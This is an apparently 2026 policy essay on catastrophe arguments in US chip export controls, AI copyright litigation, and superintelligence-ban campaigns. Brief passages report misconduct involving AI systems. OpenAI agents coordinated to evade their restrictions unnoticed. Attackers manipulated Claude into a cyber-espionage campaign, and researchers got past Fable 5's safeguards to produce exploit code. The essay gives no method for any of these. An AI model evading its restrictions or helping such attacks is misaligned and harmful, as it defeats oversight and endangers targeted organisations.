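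When BIS announced the controls on 7 October 2022, it said that China was using advanced chips to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. This was before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost eight months before the extinction statement. But officials already had aims beyond limiting China's military. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and a few other technologies.

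The 2022 rule covered only fast chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek used that chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted chips like the H800 too, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, to stay under the new limits. The Bureau still gave a military reason, calling the chips "critical for military advantage". Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes further rules from the last weeks of Biden's term, including one in December 2024 that extended American controls over products made abroad.

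Catastrophic misuse became a prominent official reason for chip export controls in January 2025, with the AI diffusion rule. The rule let close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, at first those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A White House fact sheet warned that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyber attacks. That concern fits a worldwide rule better than one about China, because terrorists can operate from anywhere.

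The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The department could give this reason without denying the danger, but it gave the danger little weight against the harm to business.

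Sales to China then resumed in stages. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's score, if the government received 25%.

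The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider each application on its merits. Nvidia must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers. An independent laboratory must check the chips, and buyers must screen remote users. BIS justified the change by citing the need to maintain "technological superiority". The conditions protect American supply and try to exclude military users, but they do not address the safety of the models buyers train.

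The half-share limit may not restrict much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The limit would allow that many once American customers had received six million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people familiar with the matter.

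The administration has been much stricter about indirect access. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe guidance that BIS issued on 31 May to clarify that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are. On 16 November BIS announced a rule on data centres abroad that serve such companies. Johnson (2026) reports that it also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. The rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models" ("SI" is "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI). This is broader than the 2022 reason, because it treats a capable Chinese model as a threat whoever uses it. BIS says the rule also rescinded the diffusion rule, 18 months after the agency announced that it would do so.

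By late 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s for use in China but faced new obstacles to renting the same chips in Malaysia. It is hard to find a safety reason for that combination, because officials would learn more about a Chinese developer's work from a data centre in Malaysia than from one in China.

### Anthropic's case for the controls

Chhabra testified on 2 December 2025, six days before Trump's announcement about the H200. He told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said China had plenty of electricity and engineers and lagged seriously only in computing power. He urged the administration to refuse sales of the H200 and similar chips, tighten controls on chip-making machines, stop Chinese companies from using American chips and models remotely, and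 promote a common safety standard among allies.

Chhabra's testimony is mostly about power. He argued that a Chinese lead would give the Communist Party military advantages and let it spread authoritarian values. He also described a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The campaign is good evidence of danger from misuse, but it does not fit the case for chip controls well, because the attackers used an American model running on chips available to Anthropic. Tighter control of remote access would address this threat more directly.

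Chhabra discussed safety from accidents only briefly. He said that the main Chinese developers rarely publish tests for misalignment, and proposed that allies ask all developers to do so. He did not say that controls would give alignment researchers more time. He wanted America to keep "as large of a lead as possible", the same words Sullivan had used in 2022. Chhabra worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic.

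He also seems to have overstated the gap. He said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as Chinese ones and that American companies probably made a hundred times as many, implying a 400-fold difference. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Some of the difference between these figures may come from what was counted, since many of Huawei's chips contain parts made in Taiwan. A 25-fold gap still supports his main point.

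Amodei made the better-known comparison in January 2026, when he told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, uses the same comparison to mock the idea that America wins whenever other countries use its technology. In the essay he also ties the controls to safety, arguing that slowing authoritarian governments for a few years would give democracies extra time, which they could use to build AI more carefully. Quartz lists chip controls among several proposals in the essay that were designed to gain time without freezing progress.

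Nuclear bombs are a poor comparison for chips, because a bomb has one use, while a data centre can also translate documents and design medicines. Uranium centrifuges are closer, because the same machines make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, depending on how long the owner runs them. The world handles centrifuges partly through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. This comparison therefore supports seeking a bargain with China as well as a ban. Amodei offered no such bargain in January, but his September plan to pace development came closer to one because it included coordination with China.

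### Nvidia's case against them

Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed the controls for years. In Taipei in May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of Biden's term, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the determination and government support to catch up. He has also argued that America should want the many AI researchers in China to build on American technology, and that the Chinese army would avoid chips that Washington could cut off. In November 2025, when the industry was asking whether China was about to win the AI race (Nolan, 2025), Huang told the Financial Times that it would. He soon added that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America had to race ahead.

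Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when licences are available, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. But China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan set targets for domestic production, and Chhabra argues that Beijing will buy American chips only until it no longer has to.

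The shortage of Huawei chips is a bigger problem for Huang's argument. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei cannot make enough chips for its home market. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's sales add to Chinese computing power and take little business from Huawei. Huang's argument will be stronger once Huawei can meet demand, because Chinese developers could then choose between the two companies. The controls on chipmaking machines are meant to delay that increase in Huawei's production.

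His argument about software is stronger. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, which is why Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Developers who can't get them have to help fix the Chinese software, and those improvements will last after the controls end. The controls therefore gain time now but somewhat reduce American influence later. That trade is reasonable for someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years, but bad for someone who expects it in twenty.

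Nvidia's credibility on enforcement has suffered. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) recounts that Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board reinstated him within two weeks. PBS News reported that on 3 December he told a Senate hearing he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Huang says that Nvidia complied with the controls, and the government has presented no evidence that the company broke the law. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it also shows that Chinese buyers still want the chips enough to break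 the law for them.

### Would a treaty be harder?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think the controls, or the way their supporters defend them, could prevent the agreement with China that would reduce the danger most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the controls but thinks Amodei's "aggressively adversarial framing" is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Chinese officials who hear that America wants the largest possible lead have little reason to believe it wants a joint slowdown.

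Beijing links security talks to other grievances. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. American officials make similar connections. On the day BIS announced the November 2026 rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. That day he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

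Export controls evidently do not rule out a treaty, since Washington and Moscow signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972, while America and its allies were restricting sales of computers to the Soviet bloc. Controls might even help to bring a treaty about, because America could offer to relax them. Chips also make an agreement easier to check, because the data centres that house them are hard to hide. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images of its cooling towers, as Cottier and Bye did, though the wide range of their estimates shows that a treaty would need inspectors too. Counting chips would become harder if most Chinese ones came from factories whose output only Beijing knew.

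### The controls reach Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic itself. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June a letter from Lutnick barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone, and later explained that it could not check users' nationality in real time.

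Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Both uses of the law were new. BIS had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The US House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to do so. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

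The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including much weaker ones. If so, the breach gave attackers almost nothing new. The government has not published evidence to the contrary, but Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as minor.

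On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. The same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

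The danger behind the order was real, but export law was poorly suited to addressing it. Export law restricts access by nationality, but people of any nationality can bypass a safeguard. An American criminal could legally have kept using Fable, while the foreign engineers who helped build its defences could not. The order reduced the risk only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality and shut the models off for all of them.

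Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already named a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which counts against the suspicion, though a request is milder than an order. A Commerce Department spokesman said that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

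Anthropic's objection was consistent with what it had asked for. Chhabra had urged the government to restrict model access for companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern, which Anthropic had already done itself, whereas the June order covered all foreigners. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. That view is much easier to hold about other companies' products, so it counts in Anthropic's favour that it kept to it in June.

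### Testing the controls

Whether chip export controls follow from catastrophe risk depends on the catastrophe. They are clearly relevant to misuse of Chinese models and to military uses of AI. They are relevant to loss of control only if American developers use the time the controls give them to be careful, and until the summer of 2026 the leading developers mostly used it to build faster. Almost no catastrophe risk justifies selling H200s to China while restricting its access to rented ones.

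Chip export controls do well on independence from catastrophe arguments, because officials adopted them for military reasons before AI extinction became a subject of ordinary politics. Catastrophe arguments therefore contributed little to the policy, and the controls would probably survive if everyone stopped believing in AI extinction.

Anthropic's independence is more doubtful. Chips are scarce, so each one sold to China may be one that an American developer cannot buy, which is why BIS requires exporters to certify that their sales will not hurt American orders. A shortage in China also weakens the companies whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude. But Amodei was already asking the Senate to secure the chip supply chain in July 2023, when Chinese models were no commercial threat to Anthropic. His position has also cost the company money, since it cut off companies with majority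 Chinese ownership in September 2025 and one of its executives put the cost at several hundred million dollars at most. The ban partly served to protect Anthropic, however, because it made it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Claude. Nvidia has at least as strong an interest in opposing the controls, so legislators have no neutral expert among the companies.

The administration is the least consistent. If American chips would help China build models as dangerous as Ratcliffe says, a 25% payment to the Treasury does not make the sale safer. The H200's score is almost seven times that of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China just before the change, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects large sales to erode the American lead significantly. This weakens the defense officials could offer, that the H200 is no longer the best chip and that they still ban the best ones.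 Anthropic is more consistent, though Chhabra's wish for the largest possible lead fits badly with Amodei's wish to use up some of it.

It is hardest to judge whether the controls are proportionate. Controls on chip-making machines are narrow and hard to evade, and China would need many years to replace the most advanced machines. Controls on the chips themselves affect far more people, including civilian researchers, and need constant updating as buyers find ways round them. A government mainly concerned about safety could keep the ban on selling chips but let Chinese companies rent them in supervised data centres, with limits on the largest training runs. That would probably reduce the danger almost as much, and it would show China that America did not object to Chinese hospitals and universities having AI. But America would give up part of its lead, which is why Chhabra opposes renting.

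Export controls designed to gain time would also include conditions for lifting them. BIS could publish the terms on which China might buy advanced chips again, such as admitting inspectors to its largest data centres and accepting the same tests as American developers. None of the rules since 2022 contains such an offer, so Chinese officials have little reason to think the controls are about safety.

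## What did catastrophe claims do in the copyright dispute?

Much of the best text for training large AI models is under copyright. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect its use of copyrighted text, arguing that China would otherwise win the AI race. Performers and writers who wanted payment opposed the request, and some of them had also backed campaigns against dangerous AI. Each side could accuse the other of citing a larger danger to win a dispute about money.

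### What the law allows

American copyright law lets people copy protected work without permission if the use is "fair". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on its market. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or meaning, is more likely to count as fair. AI developers call training transformative because a model learns patterns from text and rarely reprints it. Copyright owners reply that models compete with them and that developers could buy licences. Congress has not settled whether training is fair use.

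EU copyright law allows text and data mining, but copyright owners can opt out of commercial uses. Under Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, companies that sell models in the EU should respect those opt-outs wherever they train. British law allows mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024, the British government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out. In March 2026 it said it would make no immediate change, according to Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration*.

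### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI spent little more than a page of its submission on copyright. It first made the legal argument that its models create something new without eroding the value of the works they learn from. It then called fair use "a matter of national security". It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies have no fair use.

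For this version of the race argument to work, OpenAI had to show that Chinese developers can use any material they like, that American developers would lose access to the same material, and that the loss would decide the race.

OpenAI offered no evidence of what Chinese companies had trained on. It inferred that they had free access to data from the state's support for important industries, and said elsewhere that China "likely" had all the same data already. Chinese law does not grant that free access. China's 2023 rules on public AI services require developers to respect intellectual property when they train, and in 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI company liable for producing images of the Japanese character Ultraman. But Chinese officials probably do little to protect American newspapers and novels from Chinese developers, so OpenAI's premise may be roughly true in practice.

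The premise about access is the weakest. If developers lost in court, they would need permission, which they can often buy. OpenAI knew this because it had already signed licensing deals with publishers including News Corp and Vox Media. The submission treats losing fair use as losing access, which would be true only if most copyright owners refused to sell permission or were too hard to find.

OpenAI's own account of AI progress weakens the claim that data would decide the race. Its submission said that improvements had come mainly from training compute and data "until recently", but that OpenAI could now also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it worked on them. China would still be short of chips whatever American judges decided about books. Losing some data could slow American companies, but OpenAI did not estimate by how much.

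The submission also describes Chinese models as more likely to explain how to steal intellectual property, and attributes this to the Communist Party's contempt for American rights. The complaint is awkward because the same submission asks for freedom to copy without permission.

### Why OpenAI did not propose payment

OpenAI made four copyright proposals, none of which involved paying authors. It wanted the government to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, check whether those rules limited access to data, open up more government data, and intervene in lawsuits when "pro-innovation principles" were at risk.

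OpenAI probably had a legal reason to avoid the subject of payment. One of the four factors in fair use is the effect on the market for the original work, and the federal appeals court that covers New York held in 1994 that lost licensing fees can count if a workable market for licences exists. The New York Times was suing OpenAI in that court's territory. If OpenAI had told the White House that a licensing scheme would work, the newspaper's lawyers could have quoted it. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in a brief against OpenAI that "robust" licensing markets for AI training already exist.

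Licences also face a serious practical objection. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who has long defended fair use for computational copying, argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) that licensing can handle millions of rights, as it does in music, but not billions. The deals that make headlines cover a tiny fraction of the data that leading models need. If a developer needed a contract for each of a billion web pages, and each contract cost $10 to arrange, it would spend $10 billion before paying any owner.

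A levy would avoid most of that disadvantage. Congress could let developers train on any published work and require them to pay a share of their revenue into a fund for authors. American companies would then have the same data as Chinese ones and would be worse off only by the amount of the levy. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A fund of $1 billion a year would have been less than 1% of the average yearly spending under that plan. Dividing the money fairly would be difficult, but disputes over it would not give China the lead.

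### Google and the Foundation for American Innovation

Google asked the White House for much the same freedom without the national security argument. *Google stresses importance of fair use in comment to White House* (2025), published on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks copyright lawsuits, reproduces the paragraph, which mentions neither China nor security. Google argued that copyright exceptions help AI learn from public material and speed up science, and spare developers "unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data owners. This at least explains why Google did not want to negotiate, but the paragraph gives no evidence for its claim that training leaves owners largely unharmed.

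Google complained in the same submission that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. Google (2025) made a competitiveness argument to the British government, saying it was "no coincidence" that AI had taken root in countries with flexible copyright laws, such as Japan and Singapore. Japanese law has allowed AI training on copyrighted works since 2019, yet none of the leading developers is Japanese. Copyright exceptions may help, but they evidently matter less than chips, money and engineers.

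The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the most detailed security case in its *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), which adapted a paper called *Copyright, AI, and Great Power Competition*. The comment counted 39 open lawsuits against developers. Damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful, so a developer that copied millions of works could owe billions or even trillions of dollars. Some plaintiffs also wanted courts to order the destruction of models. The armed forces adapt commercial models, so they would be harmed too.

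This is a better argument than OpenAI's because it identifies something that could suddenly disable an American company. But the foundation asked Congress to declare that "all forms" of AI training are fair use, although a cap on damages and a ban on destroying models would have removed the danger it described. It also called the lawsuits an "existential risk" to AI companies, meaning that they could bankrupt them.

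The foundation overstated China's rules when it claimed that they exempt models built for business or research from copyright limits. China's 2023 measures do not apply to AI services that companies keep from the public, but those companies must still follow ordinary copyright law. The foundation was more generous to authors than OpenAI on opt-outs. It wanted a common technical standard for them, while OpenAI listed Europe's opt-outs among the obstacles to AI.

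Anthropic warns about catastrophe more than most companies and was also facing a copyright suit, but the six priorities it listed for the government that month did not include copyright.

### Performers and writers

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 in September 2024. More than 100 actors, directors and musicians, including Jane Fonda and J. J. Abrams, sent him a separate letter. They warned about biological weapons and cyber attacks, and presented the bill as protection for everyone rather than for artists in particular.

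The union had a separate dispute with technology and film companies over AI, a central issue in its 2023 strike, when actors demanded consent and payment before studios used digital copies of them. SB 1047 didn't address pay, consent or copyright. The union pursued those aims through other bills, and Newsom signed two of them on 17 September 2024, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. One restricts contracts that let companies replace a performer with a digital replica, and the other protects dead performers. The union's members therefore had little to gain from the safety bill, apart from any benefit of weakening AI companies in general.

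A clearer overlap appeared in 2025. On 15 March more than 400 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter urging the White House to reject the copyright proposals from OpenAI and Google. The signatories included the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, according to TheWrap's *New York Times’ OpenAI Copyright Lawsuit to Move Forward, Federal Judge Rules*. In October he also signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. So did the actor and writer Stephen Fry, who had complained in 2023 that someone used AI to clone his voice from his Harry Potter audiobooks.

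Gordon-Levitt had argued since 2023 that AI companies should pay the people whose work they train on. When he signed the superintelligence statement, his comment dealt mainly with AI that imitates people, harms children and makes money from advertising. He evidently did not share all of Hinton's or Bengio's reasons for signing. But a ban on superintelligence would not get actors paid, and he did not present payment as a way to prevent extinction. This looks like an alliance between people with different complaints about the same companies.

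The signatories of the copyright letter answered their opponents' claim about national power with one of their own, saying that American entertainment supports 2.3 million jobs and underpins the country's influence abroad. Neither claim settles whether AI training is fair use.

Writers disagree about whether AI training is fair use. Authors Alliance (2025), a group for authors who want their work to reach a wide audience, told the White House that the case for fair use is strong and that legislation confirming it would help.

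### What the government did with it

Trump adopted much of OpenAI's position in a speech on 23 July 2025, the day he launched the AI Action Plan. His main arguments were practical. He said that a successful AI programme could not pay for every article or book it learned from, which was "not doable", and that people also learn by reading. He also said that China was not paying. The plan itself made no proposal about copyright and training, although OpenAI, Google and hundreds of entertainers had written to the White House about the issue.

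The US Copyright Office had reached a different view in a May report, concluding that some training would be fair use and some would not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The office was most critical of commercial developers that copy large collections of works, especially pirated ones, to produce material that competes with those works. The office also argued that supporting both the AI and creative industries would best serve American leadership, and recommended leaving the licensing market to grow on its own. Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared. Democrats linked the two events, but the administration did not give the report as its reason.

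In March 2026 the White House told Congress that it believed training AI on copyrighted work was lawful but would let the courts decide. It asked legislators to consider ways for copyright owners to bargain collectively with AI companies, as long as the law did not say when developers needed a licence. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican with many musicians among her voters, had published a draft bill that differed from the White House's plan on copyright, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

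The administration had said that the courts should decide the issue, but on 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in court supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other copyright owners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that AI is critical to national security, and that rules which make AI much harder to develop give an advantage to adversaries who ignore them. Waldvogel's *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit* (2026) reports that Stanley Woodward, one of the lawyers who signed the statement, wrote on social media that the administration would never let a mistaken view of copyright put the nation at a disadvantage.

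Most of the statement concerns ordinary copyright law, and it is more cautious than OpenAI had been. In a footnote, the department takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible or would pose "an existential threat to the American AI industry". It claims only that compulsory licences would hamper innovation and favour foreign competitors. It also argues that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees. That is a fair objection to a fixed price, but not to a levy on revenue.

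The department wrote that models can help security officials draw conclusions from facts reported in New York Times articles, according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Richer, 2026). This is a weak example of a security benefit because copyright does not protect facts, and the government can afford a licence to the newspaper. The Times replied that both industries could thrive if AI companies paid fairly.

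Not everyone who agreed with the department on the law welcomed its help. Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) supports the department's reading of fair use but says this Justice Department has no credibility. Sag called the filing a huge victory for OpenAI but noted that the judge could ignore it.

### What the courts decided

No judge relied on national security in the three leading American rulings on AI training.

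In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, calling it "spectacularly" transformative. He also ruled that Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. The sum was large for Anthropic in 2025, but it equals about eight days of revenue at the $65 billion annual rate the company had reached by the following summer. Anthropic has since released some of the world's most capable models.

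Alsup also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. At $10 each, seven million second-hand books would have cost $70 million, less than a twentieth of the settlement. Pirating books saved Anthropic time and money, but the company did not need to do so to keep up with China.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors suing it had made weak arguments and offered little evidence. He thought other authors might win by showing that AI-written books were flooding the market for theirs. He also called the claim that adverse copyright rulings would stop AI development "ridiculous". If copyrighted works were as necessary as the companies said, he wrote, the companies would find a way to pay for them. This is the closest any American judge has come to addressing OpenAI's warning that the race would be over.

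The security argument had its fullest test in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, trained its search engine for court opinions partly on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. It lost in February 2025. On appeal, Ross argued that the decision "risks ending the American lead in AI development", Law360 reported. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ross told the judges fair use was "paramount" to national security and cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as evidence that the government relied heavily on AI. Ross later also cited the Justice Department's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not help Ross.

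The appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026, four weeks after the Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI case. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She reasoned that the headnotes were original and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to build a direct competitor. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. Ross's product found passages in existing opinions and generated no new text, so OpenAI can still argue that its case is different.

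OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers have asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide fair use before a trial. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). The final briefs were due on 6 November. Both figures concern copying and markets, which Stein must weigh under the law.

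### Did the danger justify free copying?

The argument about the race with China is relevant to whether American developers can get data, but it has little to do with whether they should pay for it. Most of the legal dispute is about payment, which is also the part that matters most to authors. Ross's use of the argument was the weakest, because losing a search engine for American court opinions would not have helped China.

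OpenAI wanted AI training to count as fair use long before it cited the race with China. It told the US patent office in 2019 that training was fair use, and in its evidence to a British parliamentary committee, published in January 2024, it said that nobody could train leading models without copyrighted material. In those years it relied on legal and practical arguments. It began using the race argument in 2025, when the administration cared a great deal about China and a lawsuit could cost OpenAI billions. The race argument was probably an addition to OpenAI's case, and the company would have wanted the same result without it. Sag also wanted fair use for AI long before the race with China became a popular reason, but his argument is about what copyright protects, so it does not depend on China's strength.

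OpenAI has been inconsistent about opt-outs. In January 2024 it said it let publishers opt out of training "because it's the right thing to do", and fourteen months later it told the White House that Europe's opt-outs were repressing innovation. It could answer that a voluntary opt-out is easier to manage than a legal one. The administration has been inconsistent too. In January 2026 it allowed China to buy H200 chips, which probably helped Chinese developers more than a licence fee in New York would.

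The performers do better than the companies on the consistency test, because SB 1047 addressed the dangers the performers named and gave them nothing they were demanding for themselves. But the test is less informative about the performers. They were not building AI, so they gave up little by warning about it.

Federal law already provides a narrower measure than free copying for work that national security really requires. If the government authorises a contractor to copy protected works on its behalf, the copyright owners cannot sue the contractor but can claim compensation from the government. Officials could use this power to train models for the armed forces on any book or newspaper they needed, and the owners would still be paid. The Justice Department cites the law in a footnote to its statement, where it denies that the government had authorised any of the copying in the case.

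## Who uses catastrophe arguments against the AI industry?

Critics of AI companies can use warnings of catastrophe as easily as the companies can. Since 2025, a mixed group of politicians and campaigners has cited the danger of extinction to argue for a ban on superintelligence and a halt to building data centres. Some fear AI itself, while others mainly object to the people who own it.

### The superintelligence statement

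The statement that Gordon-Levitt and Fry signed appeared on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted the first signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000. Prince Harry signed it, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

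The statement's signatories wanted different things. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for a safety requirement. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes his comment that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate precautions. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Bannon's broadcasts attack technology billionaires and "transhumanism", the idea of using technology to change what human beings are. The statement's preamble could appeal to each of them because the dangers it lists range from unemployment and lost dignity to extinction.

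The two conditions for lifting the prohibition hide the disagreement. Russell's concern would presumably end once scientists knew how to control such a system, but a public afraid of losing its jobs could refuse consent to a system that every scientist considered safe. People could therefore sign without choosing between a temporary safety rule and a permanent public veto.

### What Sanders and Casar would ban

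Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, bases the case mainly on recent accidents. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to get round their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused training after the July breach.

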